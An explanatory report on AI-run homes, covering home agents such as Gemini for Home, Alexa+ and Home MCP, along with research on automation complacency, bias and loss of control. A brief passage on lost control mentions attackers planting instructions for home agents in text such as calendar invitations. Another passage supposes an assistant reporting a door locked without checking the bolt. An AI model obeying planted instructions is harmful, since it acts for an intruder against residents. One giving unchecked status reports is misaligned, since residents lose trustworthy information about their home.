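# AI-run homes: dependence, lost skills and human control

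## What an AI-run home is and how it works

In a smart home, residents can monitor and operate devices such as lights, locks, heating and cameras over a network. Until recently, nearly all of these homes ran on explicit instructions, which residents gave by tapping an app, speaking a set phrase to a smart speaker, or writing a rule in advance. Since 2025, Amazon and Google have been putting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, between the residents and the devices. The model reads the state of the home, interprets loosely worded requests, and sometimes acts without being asked. An AI system that does this is a home agent.

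People have handed household tasks to machines, such as washing machines, for more than a century. A home agent also takes over some of the judgement, such as when a room is too cold or whether a noise at the door matters. The worry is that residents will come to rely on it, will forget or never learn how to do what it does for them, or will find that the house no longer does what they want. Full automation is the extreme case, in which machines handle all of a household's routine decisions and physical chores. That would also require household robots, since a home agent can start a dishwasher but cannot load one.

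### Where the idea came from

In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published an article in *Scientific American* called "The Computer for the 21st Century". He expected computers to shrink and multiply until a single room held hundreds of them, and people to stop noticing them, much as literate adults read a street sign without noticing that they are reading. He called this ubiquitous computing. In one scene, a bedroom alarm clock detects that its owner is stirring and offers her coffee, which is made only after she mumbles yes.

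The term "ambient intelligence" came from industry seven years later. In 1998 the management board of Philips Research commissioned workshops on where consumer electronics might go over the next 25 years. The consultants who ran them, Eli Zelkha and Brian Epstein of Palo Alto Ventures, coined the term with their colleagues. It means computing that is built into a place, senses the people there and acts without being asked each time. The European Commission's advisory group on information-society technologies, known as ISTAG, took up the idea in a series of reports, beginning in 2001 with scenarios for life in 2010. The Commission then used the idea to launch the information-society part of its next research programme, with a budget of 3.7 billion euros.

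ISTAG argued that ambient intelligence should help people build knowledge and skills, and that ordinary people should find it easy to live with and control. Both conditions are still in dispute.

The first products to reach large numbers of homes were more modest. Amazon's Echo speaker, on sale from 2014, needed a wake word and a fairly exact command. The older ambition has since come back. Google (2026) told developers it was aiming for a home that does more than wait for commands and "proactively cares for the people inside it".

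### One event, from sensor to record

Suppose a sensor on a living-room wall measures 17 degrees Celsius at six on a January evening. The sensor sends the reading by radio to a hub, a small, always-on computer that passes messages between devices. The hub used to be a separate box, but Amazon (2026) now builds one into its cheapest new speaker, the $99.99 Echo Dot, so lights, locks and thermostats connect directly to the speaker.

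From there the reading can take one of two routes, both of which Google offers to device makers. Under Matter, an open industry standard, a device connects locally. In a cloud-to-cloud connection, the thermostat reports to its maker's server, which exchanges messages with Google's. The second route has more points where it can fail. A thermostat can disappear from the app because the link between two online accounts has expired, even though the boiler is working. This happens often enough that Google (2026) announced in its April release notes a prompt that appears when an expired link is the cause and lets residents repair it with one tap.

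Next, software decides how to respond to the temperature of 17 degrees. It may run in the thermostat, in the hub or on a company's server. Large language models mostly run on servers, so controlling a lamp by talking to an assistant may require the internet even if the lamp connects locally. A cloud outage can leave working devices without instructions. The decision becomes a short command, such as "set the target to 20". The thermostat closes a switch, the boiler fires, and the thermostat reports its new state.

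In the last step, the system records what happened and when. Over time this record becomes fairly intimate, and it can show how long the lights stayed on, how many loads of laundry ran in a week and who came to the door. Any software that tries to predict what the household will want tomorrow also uses this record.

### Three ways of making the decision

An AI-run home differs from an older smart home in how it decides what to do. The simplest method is a routine, a stored rule that makes a device act when some condition holds. For example, a routine might heat the living room to 20 degrees if it falls below 18 between six and ten in the evening. The list of possible conditions keeps growing. In March 2026, Google (2026) added more, including when a security system is armed and when a device is plugged in. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers use the term, Lassiter and Bent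 (2026) class this type of software as reactive, meaning that it has rules linking conditions to actions but no internal picture of its surroundings. Its weakness, they note, is that it can act only in situations that someone thought of beforehand.

A second method is to learn a schedule. The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, records when people turn the heating up and down and builds a timetable from the pattern. If the household has turned the heating up at half past five on most winter evenings, the room will already be warm at six instead of at 17 degrees. The timetable comes from the residents' habits, including ones they have since dropped, rather than from a rule someone wrote. A timetable learned in a normal month will be wrong in the week when a grandparent comes to stay. Residents can correct it with an override, which means cancelling or changing what the automation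 has chosen. Some overrides take only a turn of a dial, while others need a button that the maker has to provide, such as the one Google added in May 2026 to pause a thermostat's use of outdoor temperatures in heating and cooling the home.

A home agent instead relies on a language model, which receives the resident's words along with a list of the devices, their rooms and their current states. The model then calls a tool, a function that fetches information or changes something, and other software turns that call into a command. A resident can therefore ask for the living room to be "a little warmer", one of Google's own examples, and let the model choose the temperature. Amazon's new assistant, Alexa+, goes further. According to the help page *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, a resident can remark that it is dark in the room, and Alexa+ treats the remark as a reason to adjust the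 lights. The same words can be a complaint, a joke or an instruction, so the system has to infer which was meant.

The agent may also act without a spoken or typed command. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, gives two examples from Alexa+. The assistant starts a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, without leaving the decision to the resident. It also sends an alert if the garage door is unlocked after ten at night, and the resident then decides what to do.

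| | Fixed routine | Learned schedule | Home agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the choice comes from | A rule the resident wrote | The household's past adjustments | A model's reading of the request and the state of the home |
| At 17 degrees | Heats if the stored condition holds | Heats if the household usually does at this hour | Heats if someone complains of the cold, or if it infers that someone would want heat |
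| What a resident can check beforehand | The rule itself | The timetable, though not always the reason for it | The permissions and settings, but not the choice |
| Typical mistake | The right action on the wrong day | An old habit repeated | A misread intention |

Products mix these methods in ways that are easy to misjudge. With Google's camera-triggered automations, a resident types a description of an event, like "raccoon near trash bin" or "car door left open", and picks the cameras that should look for it. The action is fixed, as in an ordinary routine, but whether it runs depends on a model's judgement of a picture. Residents can read the rule but cannot tell from it exactly which scenes will set it off. Google advises customers to describe only things the camera can see clearly and to write "person" or "someone" unless they have switched on face recognition.

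The word "agent" also causes some confusion. Lassiter and Bent point out that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what an agent could do and some misjudged when a human needed to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not predict how far the agent would go with it. The study was about agents in general, but in a home the same uncertainty would also affect residents who never chose the agent.

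### What is on sale in late 2026

Google's product is Gemini for Home, named after the company's family of language models. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* says early access began in October 2025. On 25 November 2026, Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, still described its users as early-access users and said the older Google Assistant would be retired from home devices in August 2027. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, the assistant is available in twenty countries, and controlling devices by voice is free. Searching camera footage by voice requires the most expensive subscription, as does the Home Brief, a daily summary of what the cameras saw. If one household member switches to Gemini, the change applies to everyone in the home and to compatible devices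 added later, and the home cannot switch back.

Residents can also have Google's software write their automations. With Help me create, a subscription feature listed in Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, a person types a description of an automation and the app produces a version to edit and save. The saved automation then runs as a fixed rule, without further use of the AI model.

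Amazon's equivalent, Alexa+, comes free with a Prime subscription, according to Amazon's *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa*, and works through speakers, televisions, a phone app and a web browser. The devices that Amazon announced in October 2026 include a version of the Echo Studio speaker with a camera. If someone holds up a box of cereal to the camera, Alexa+ can recognise the cereal and help reorder it.

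The year's largest change in control of the home came on 16 September, when Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets AI agents from other companies read and operate a Google home. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting AI systems to outside services. Google's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server as a go-between that translates a service's responses into a form an AI application can use. Constantin's *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (2026) reports that Google named Anthropic's Claude and the agent OpenClaw among the clients. A connected agent can reach every device in the home and its event history. Early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras, count laundry loads, speak through the loudspeakers when a long task was finished, and build a control panel to replace Google's app. A parent could ask what the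 children did when they got home and receive video clips.

Google blocks agents outright from one action, unlocking a door. This limit is sensible but narrow. An agent allowed to read the doorbell and camera history could still work out when the house is usually empty, which would be useful to a burglar.

Google also warns developers that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. This places much of the risk on the customer's choice of agent. If the heating goes off on a cold night, the fault might lie with Google's connection, another company's model or the device, and the resident would have to find out which. Few people face this problem for now, because early access is limited to subscribers to the $20-a-month plan in the United States and is available only in English. A user also has to create a developer project on Google's cloud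 service and configure its credentials first.

Two months later Google widened the permissions. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, reported on 12 November that Home MCP now lets personal agents create and update a household's automations. This matters because a resident can see and reverse a single action, such as turning off a light, but an automation keeps running after the conversation has ended, possibly in a house where nobody remembers asking for it.

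### How many homes

Amazon and Google publish counts of devices and customers, not households. When it introduced Alexa+, Amazon said there were over 600 million Alexa devices. In October 2026 it said that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa experiences and talking to Alexa two to three times as much as before. Google says its programming tools for the home reach hundreds of millions of devices.

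These figures show that assistants built on language models are past the trial stage, at least at Amazon, but they do not measure how many people live in an AI-run home. One flat may hold three speakers and a dozen connected bulbs, and a customer who asks a television for a film counts as an Alexa+ user even if they own no device that the assistant could operate. The number of households that let a home agent run the heating or watch the door must be well below any of these totals, and the number that have connected an outside agent through Home MCP is surely far smaller still.

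### A heating system fails in January

Several things can go wrong when people rely on a machine, and everyday talk of "depending on technology" doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose an automated system has run a family's heating for three winters without trouble. One night in January it stops, and by morning the house is at 11 degrees.

Nobody in the family has checked the boiler or the temperature log since autumn, although the boiler is old and its pressure has been dropping for weeks. This is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants. If a machine rarely fails and its failures do little harm, someone who rarely checks it may be using their time well rather than being complacent.

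One of the parents wakes at four, feels cold, looks at the app and sees "Heating on, 20 degrees". She believes it and fetches another blanket, though touching the radiator would have shown her whether the heating was working. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. She would have made the same mistake if the app had shown nothing and she had assumed that a fault would trigger an alert. A complacent person would not have checked at all, but she checked the app and trusted it over the cold she felt.

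Dependence means being unable to do something, or able to do it only with great difficulty or expense, when the system that usually does it is missing. For example, a family depends on the boiler maker's server if the boiler accepts commands only from that server and the house has no stove or electric heater. Dependence comes from the house and its supplies as much as from the people in it, so a heating engineer living there could be just as cold if the server failed. A manual fallback, which is a way to work a device by hand when its software, network or supplier fails, would help.

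Perhaps the boiler has such a fallback, with a switch and a reset procedure behind the front panel. The father has forgotten the procedure, and his teenage daughter never learned it. Both are cases of deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Deskilling can occur without dependence. A family that can't restart its boiler will manage well enough if it has two fan heaters and a neighbour who understands boilers.

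Loss of control, the broadest of the terms, means being unable to make the home do what one wants or to stop it doing what one does not want. The family has lost control of its heating this morning, and would have lost it just as much if the system had worked perfectly but held every room at 27 degrees despite their attempts to turn it down. Actually having control is different from having a sense of agency, which is the feeling that one is the cause of an action and its effects. A resident who presses a thermostat button that has no effect, just as the heating comes on by timetable, feels that they turned it on even though they did not control it.

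### Four causes of lost control

A resident may lose control of the home because of an error, a company, another person or an intruder, and the results can look the same to them.

Errors are the most ordinary cause. In November 2026 Google fixed a fault that made Gemini answer that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music. Another fault made it lose track of which lights a resident had just turned off, so a request to turn them back on could fail. Earlier in the year it had confused morning with evening when setting alarms. Such errors matter more when the device is a boiler than when it is a speaker. Makers can reduce them with better models and simple precautions. Since November, for example, Gemini can ask a follow-up question when several devices match a request, where before it might have guessed.

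A company can take control away from a customer even when everything works as designed. It may retire a product, raise a price or move a function to a more expensive plan, often under terms the customer accepted years earlier. Google, for example, has announced that it will retire its older assistant from home devices in 2027, although customers will get a successor. An expired bank card can have a similar effect, since Google pauses a Premium subscription when a payment fails, and the subscriber's paid features depend on that subscription.

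Other people in the household, or a landlord, may have permissions that a resident lacks. In a Google home, the household managers decide whether guests and children can search the video history. When a parent asks an agent for clips of the children, the parent gains oversight of the house and the children lose some of their say over who watches them, even though the system is working as intended. Researchers who measured "user control" by asking only the parent would find an improvement.

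An intruder can get into a home system by guessing a password or exploiting a flaw in a device. Home agents add another route, because they read text as part of their work and an attacker may be able to plant instructions in that text, such as in a calendar invitation.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer errors, but it does not protect a tenant from a landlord or a customer from a discontinued service. A wall switch helps when the software guesses wrong, when a server fails and during many remote attacks. It helps much less when someone's partner controls the heating, because the partner can reach the switch too.

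## Theories of why people stop watching reliable machines

The family whose boiler failed in January had not looked at its pressure gauge since autumn. Researchers have seen the same behaviour for decades, even in people whose job is to watch machines, such as pilots and nuclear plant operators, but they disagree about what causes it and whether it is always a mistake.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants, where operators in a control room supervise automatic equipment. Bainbridge argued that designers of such plants tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate everything they can. The operator gets the remaining tasks, which can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. The two main tasks are monitoring the automatic system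 and dealing with its failures, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants make operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Plants use computers for certain decisions because computers make them faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

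Taking over is hard because skills fade when people don't use them. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, making the output swing around the target. After a long spell of only monitoring, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They also lack a sense of what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. And operators have to take over just when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

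Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice.

### The same argument in a house

The tasks left to people in a smart home include changing the batteries in the lock, relinking an expired account and finding out which of two apps controls the hall light. These tasks are at least as arbitrary as those left to operators in a plant, and nobody trains residents to do them or assigns them to anyone. An operator has a shift and a supervisor, while a resident may be asleep, at work or too young to do them.

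Machines in a shared home are not necessarily watched more closely. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, warn that when several people work alongside an AI monitoring system, each may reasonably assume that a colleague or the system will catch a failure. They found very little research on this in workplaces, but the same could happen at home if two partners each think the other is checking the boiler.

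Bainbridge's half-hour limit may be too long. Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of occupational studies in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes, in settings from air traffic control to lifeguarding. They acknowledge a dispute over how well laboratory findings apply to real work, where experienced people can partly compensate. The limit matters less in a home, because nobody sits and watches a thermostat. Residents notice many failures without trying, when they feel cold or walk into a dark hallway. They are less likely to notice failures they cannot feel, such as when a camera stops recording or a leak sensor's battery goes flat. The leak sensor is an alarm, so the household has the problem Bainbridge described of noticing when an alarm has stopped working.

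Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A heat pump with an electric back-up heater may keep a house at 20 degrees after the pump itself has broken down, and the residents find out when the electricity bill arrives. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Google's prompt about an expired account link is a modest example. An assistant that reported a door as locked because it had sent the command, without checking the bolt, would hide any failure of the lock.

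Residents have one advantage over operators because they are the authority on their own comfort. If they are cold at 20 degrees, 20 degrees is too low, even if sophisticated software chose it. They lose this advantage when the software acts on things they can't perceive. For example, few people could say whether last night was the cheapest time to charge the car.

The argument is weakest for taking over by hand. Turning on a boiler manually requires flipping a switch, not fine timing, and a house cools over hours, whereas some reactor faults develop in seconds. Residents can also call a heating engineer, who stays in practice by repairing boilers all week. In Bainbridge's plants, the supervisor the operator calls may be as out of practice as the operator. A household is more likely to forget a few facts, such as where the stopcock is or how to reset the boiler.

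Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to stop. This suits much household equipment. A valve can close when a sensor detects a leak, and an oven can switch itself off. It doesn't suit winter heating or a machine that someone needs in order to breathe, because shutting those down is itself harmful.

### Where attention goes

Bainbridge attributed much of the problem to the dullness of watching. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that automation complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. People pay less attention to the automated task, which is understandable, since it usually gets done anyway.

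Researchers had generally treated automation bias separately from complacency. People make errors of omission when they assume nothing is wrong because a machine gives no warning, like ignoring a damp patch because the leak sensor is quiet. They can also make errors of commission by following a machine's wrong advice, like throwing out good food because an app reports that the freezer has thawed. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both. This would explain why the mother could feel that the house was cold and still believe the app.

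The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Telling residents in a manual to check their devices regularly is therefore unlikely to help much, particularly when they are busy making breakfast or getting a child ready to go out.

Complacency doesn't require laziness or a bad attitude, since a computer simulation that has neither can reproduce it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes such a simulation, based on networks of simple connected units. It reproduced the basic complacency effect and also the effect of occasionally handing control back to the operator.

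In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is little to do, leaving less available when something suddenly goes wrong. On this theory, the risky time in a house would be a quiet evening, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's account points to the rush at breakfast. Both theories could apply to the same family at different times of day. The house should interrupt people less if the problem is competition for attention, but leave them more to do if the problem is having too little to do.

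### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Most automated systems do part of a job, but these theories treat automation as something a person either has or lacks. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do each stage to varying degrees, which they called levels of automation.

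If someone leaves a bedroom window open in winter, a sensor registers the falling temperature (gathering) and software infers that a window is open (analysis). The software decides to turn the radiator off to avoid wasting heat (choice), and a motor closes the valve (action). At a low level of automation in the choice stage, the software would suggest a few options and wait, while at a high level it would pick one without asking.

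In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) combines stages and levels into a single "degree of automation", which rises as the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. By this measure, a home agent has a higher degree of automation than a fixed routine even when both close the same valve, because the agent also decides whether to close it.

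The lumberjack in the title stands for the prediction that a higher degree of automation helps people more while it works and hurts them more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. Wickens expects the first failure to be the worst, because it takes people completely by surprise. They have been paying less attention to what the machine is doing and understand it less well, partly because people remember their own actions better than actions something else took for them. They may also have lost the skill to do the job by hand.

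Applied to a house, the prediction is that a family whose agent runs the heating, lights and locks will have an easier time than its neighbours for, say, three winters, but will struggle more than they would on the first night the agent breaks. A family with only a display that reads "bedroom window open" has to get up and shut the window, but still knows how the house behaves.

Wickens supports the prediction with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of its 18 studies had participants who were not students, and that those four give little support to the prediction. In their own study, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to how well the operators did the task, and it improved their awareness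 of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning also cite several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped the levels, because pilots switch automatic features on and off independently. Homes also combine separate automatic features, such as a thermostat that learns, lights on a timer and an agent that handles the doorbell. Wickens has defended the scheme against similar criticism from another researcher, David Kaber, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

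The critics mainly dispute the lumberjack prediction for complex work, such as running a reactor. They accept that it may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, and most of what a home agent does is simple in that sense. The prediction may therefore apply better to a house than to a power station. But the students had come to the laboratory to do a task, and a resident may be asleep while the agent works.

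Wickens's remedy is transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing and why, along with the raw data it is using. He hopes this will make failures less harmful without giving up any of the benefits of automation. In the January house, an app that displayed the measured temperature next to the target would have alerted the mother at four in the morning, but it would not have helped the rest of the family, who were asleep.

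### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that rarely checking a machine can be rational rather than a weakness. Looking takes time, so a sensible person looks least often at the things that fail least often, and will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule. An investigator therefore needs to work out how often someone should have looked before calling them complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that the word serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault.

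Investigators use the label "complacency" freely. Aerossurance reports that when British rail investigators classified accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. In one near miss in 2015, a team walked back after lunch beside a line still open to trains because they had done so earlier without trouble. The 75% figure covers only accidents and near misses, so it doesn't show how often workers did the same thing and nothing happened.

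Engineers have tried to calculate how often a person should check a machine. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding the interval between checks that brings the greatest benefit. A much simpler calculation is enough for a house.

Imagine an automatic dehumidifier in a cellar. Going down to check it costs c minutes. It fails at an average rate of r times a day, and each day that it stands broken and unnoticed adds h minutes of cleaning. If someone checks every T days, the checks cost c/T minutes a day on average. A failure is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average and costs hT/2 minutes. Multiplying by the failure rate gives the total:

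average cost per day ≈ c/T + rhT/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when

T = √(2c/(rh))

The table assumes that a check takes 1 minute, that each day a failure goes unnoticed adds 50 minutes of cleaning, and that the household checks at the best interval for each machine. It compares a dehumidifier that fails on average once in 100 days with one that fails once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

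| | Fails once in 100 days | Fails once in 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 2 days | 20 days |
| Average time before someone finds a failure | 1 day | 10 days |
| Cleaning after an average failure | 50 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Checking over 10,000 days | 5,000 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Cleaning over 10,000 days | 5,000 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Total cost per day | 1 minute | 0.1 minute |

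The household loses a tenth as much time overall with the more reliable machine, but an average failure lasts ten times as long before anyone finds it. A visitor who saw only that the cellar looked flooded and heard that nobody had been down there for more than a week might call the family complacent, even though they had chosen the best checking schedule available.

The formula also lets us define complacency as checking too rarely to minimize lost time. A complacent family that checked the reliable machine only every 200 days would lose about half a minute a day, five times the minimum, and so would an anxious family that checked it every two days. The anxious family would lose that time in thousands of pointless trips to the cellar. The complacent one would lose almost none for years and then have, on average, more than 80 hours of cleaning.

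Checking rarely can be rational, but people don't necessarily choose the right interval. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment that compared people's choices with the calculated optimum in a task that penalized each look and each error. Participants departed from the optimum in several consistent ways.

### Where the reassurance breaks down

The calculation applies only to harm that builds up steadily and can be put right afterwards. A burst pipe does much of its damage within hours, so inspecting the pipes every two days instead of every twenty makes little difference. A smoke alarm with a dead battery does no harm until there is a fire, but then someone may die, which no amount of saved time can offset. In such cases the household needs a device that acts or sounds an alarm automatically, and a quick, regular test that it still works. For the fastest failures, Bainbridge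 argued that engineers should not build the plant if they can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences would be unacceptable.

The calculation treats h, the time lost for each day a failure goes unnoticed, as fixed, but h can rise as skills fade. A family that has not dealt with a fault for ten years will probably handle the next one badly. Suppose h for the reliable dehumidifier rises from 50 minutes to 200. The family should then check every 10 days instead of every 20, and the average time they lose doubles to 0.2 minutes a day. That is still far below the 1 minute a day they would lose with the unreliable machine. To cancel the benefit of reliability, h would have to rise a hundredfold, to 5,000 minutes. For ordinary household faults, then, lost skill makes the rare failure worse, but the reliable machine still saves time overall. The answer could be different when a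 failure hits many homes at once, because the neighbour's fan heater and the heating engineer are then in demand everywhere.

A misjudged failure rate weakens the argument more. If a family believes its dehumidifier fails once in 10,000 days when the true figure is once in 100, it will check every 20 days and lose about 5 minutes a day, five times what it would lose on the right schedule. This mistake is easy to make because a machine that fails on average once in 1,000 days still has a better than one-in-three chance of running that long, nearly three years, without a fault. Such a record is therefore weak evidence that a machine is reliable enough to ignore for weeks at a time.

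In a smart home, a good record is even weaker evidence of reliability, because a company can update the software overnight, and part of the record then comes from a version that no longer runs. Residents' estimates of reliability also depend on how often they check. If a camera stops recording for a week and recovers after an update, a family that never checked it will count that week as one in which it worked.

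## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and the feeling of control

In a laboratory, unlike in a house, an experimenter can decide when a machine fails and count the failures people miss. Much of the evidence for complacency and automation bias comes from such experiments, many of them in simulated cockpits.

### Catching what the machine misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout. For others, it switched between low and high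 every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so consistency seems to have reduced people's attention more than good performance did. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

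This supports the theory that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. It counts somewhat against the rival theory that the danger is having too little to do, although half an hour may be too short for people to get bored. Residents nearly always have something else to do, so their situation is closer to the one where people missed failures.

### What an aid adds and what it costs

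Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a similar test on 80 undergraduates. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave wrong advice six times. The experimenters told participants that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate.

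The table shows how many events the average participant handled correctly. The report doesn't state how unaided people did on the six wrong-advice events, but that figure can be calculated from its totals.

| | Number of events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid works | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Aid stays silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Aid gives wrong advice | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
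| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

People with the aid did better overall but much worse when it failed. On average, they missed 2.4 of the six events it didn't flag, while people who had never had an aid missed 0.2. They followed its wrong advice about four times in six, even though an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Only one person never followed the wrong advice, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

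Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) say in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that, in a comparison of this kind, unaided people outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. In the NASA report, that is true for the 12 events in which the aid failed, but not for all 100 events together. The aid added about 11 correct responses when it worked and lost about six when it failed. It was therefore worth having unless a mistake during one of its failures did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The simulation counted all mistakes equally, but some mistakes in a house do more harm than others. If an agent failed to mention a single flood, the damage could outweigh the benefit of years of reminders about the bins and the laundry.

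The participants underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people whether they trust their devices, since someone may say they don't trust a smart lock and still never check the bolt. Participants with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, and were no better at following the target.

Later experiments suggest that people follow a machine's wrong advice for several reasons. Some check only part of the other evidence. Some notice the contradiction but discount the evidence, as the mother in the January house did. Others look at the contradicting evidence without taking it in.

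### When people have to take over

Other experiments tested how well people take over when a machine fails. In one, an expert system (software that draws on stored specialist knowledge) made decisions in a navigation task and then failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. People whose version of the system had left them more control understood the situation better. The researchers thought the loss of understanding most likely came from people switching from working things out to passively receiving answers.

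*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) reports the meta-analysis behind the "lumberjack" prediction that the more a task is automated, the worse people perform when the automation fails. The pooled results fitted the prediction, and people's awareness of the situation also declined as automation increased. Wickens calls this decline weak but statistically significant, and warns that the correlation doesn't prove that lost awareness caused the worse performance after failures.

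Wickens also describes an experiment that tested the prediction directly, using a simplified version of NASA's simulator for a robotic arm. Some people steered the arm by hand, others steered it using an orange line that showed the right path, and a third group had an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with guidance that was always correct. On the last of seven trials, the guidance led the arm into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards failed too.

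The autopilot gave the best results when the guidance was right and the worst when it was wrong. The orange line also improved performance when the guidance was right, and people who used it did only slightly worse than the manual group when it was wrong. A home equivalent would be an app that recommends turning the heating down but leaves the resident to do it. This saves less effort than an agent that acts alone, but the resident is more likely to notice when a recommendation makes no sense.

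*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on cars that do part of the driving. In some studies, automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental work, while in others the level was similar to manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on.

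### What experimenters tried as remedies

Since simple practice doesn't cure complacency, experimenters have looked for other remedies. Changing the machine's reliability every ten minutes reduced complacency in the 1993 experiment, but people wouldn't buy a leak detector designed to become less reliable several times an hour. A maker could instead stage occasional harmless faults to keep residents alert. The experiment doesn't show how often these would be needed or whether residents would tolerate them.

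Another approach is to give people some of the work back. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. It is meant to keep automation's benefits while reducing its drawbacks. The computer simulation of complacency suggests that occasional manual work could restore attention in people too.

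*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores the related idea of keeping automation permanently at a middle level so that the operator stays involved. There may be no single best level. In *The House That Saves Me?*, Henkel, Haesler and colleagues (2025) report that studies by Mica Endsley and David Kaber linked lower automation to better performance and intermediate automation to better awareness.

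Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested people alone and in crews of two, under several kinds of instruction. Training specifically about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how many events they missed when the machine was silent. Receiving advice probably reminded people of the training, while nothing reminded them when the machine was silent. If so, teaching residents to question their home agent would help when it proposes something odd, but not when a sensor has failed.

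Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This supports the worry that two partners sharing a house may each leave the boiler to the other, or to the app.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making professional pilots accountable for how they used the automation in simulated flights. The experimenters' demands had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable regardless of those demands were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis and had not created the feeling themselves, so careful pilots may simply be the kind of people who feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. A resident's memory of checking the lock last night may be just as unreliable.

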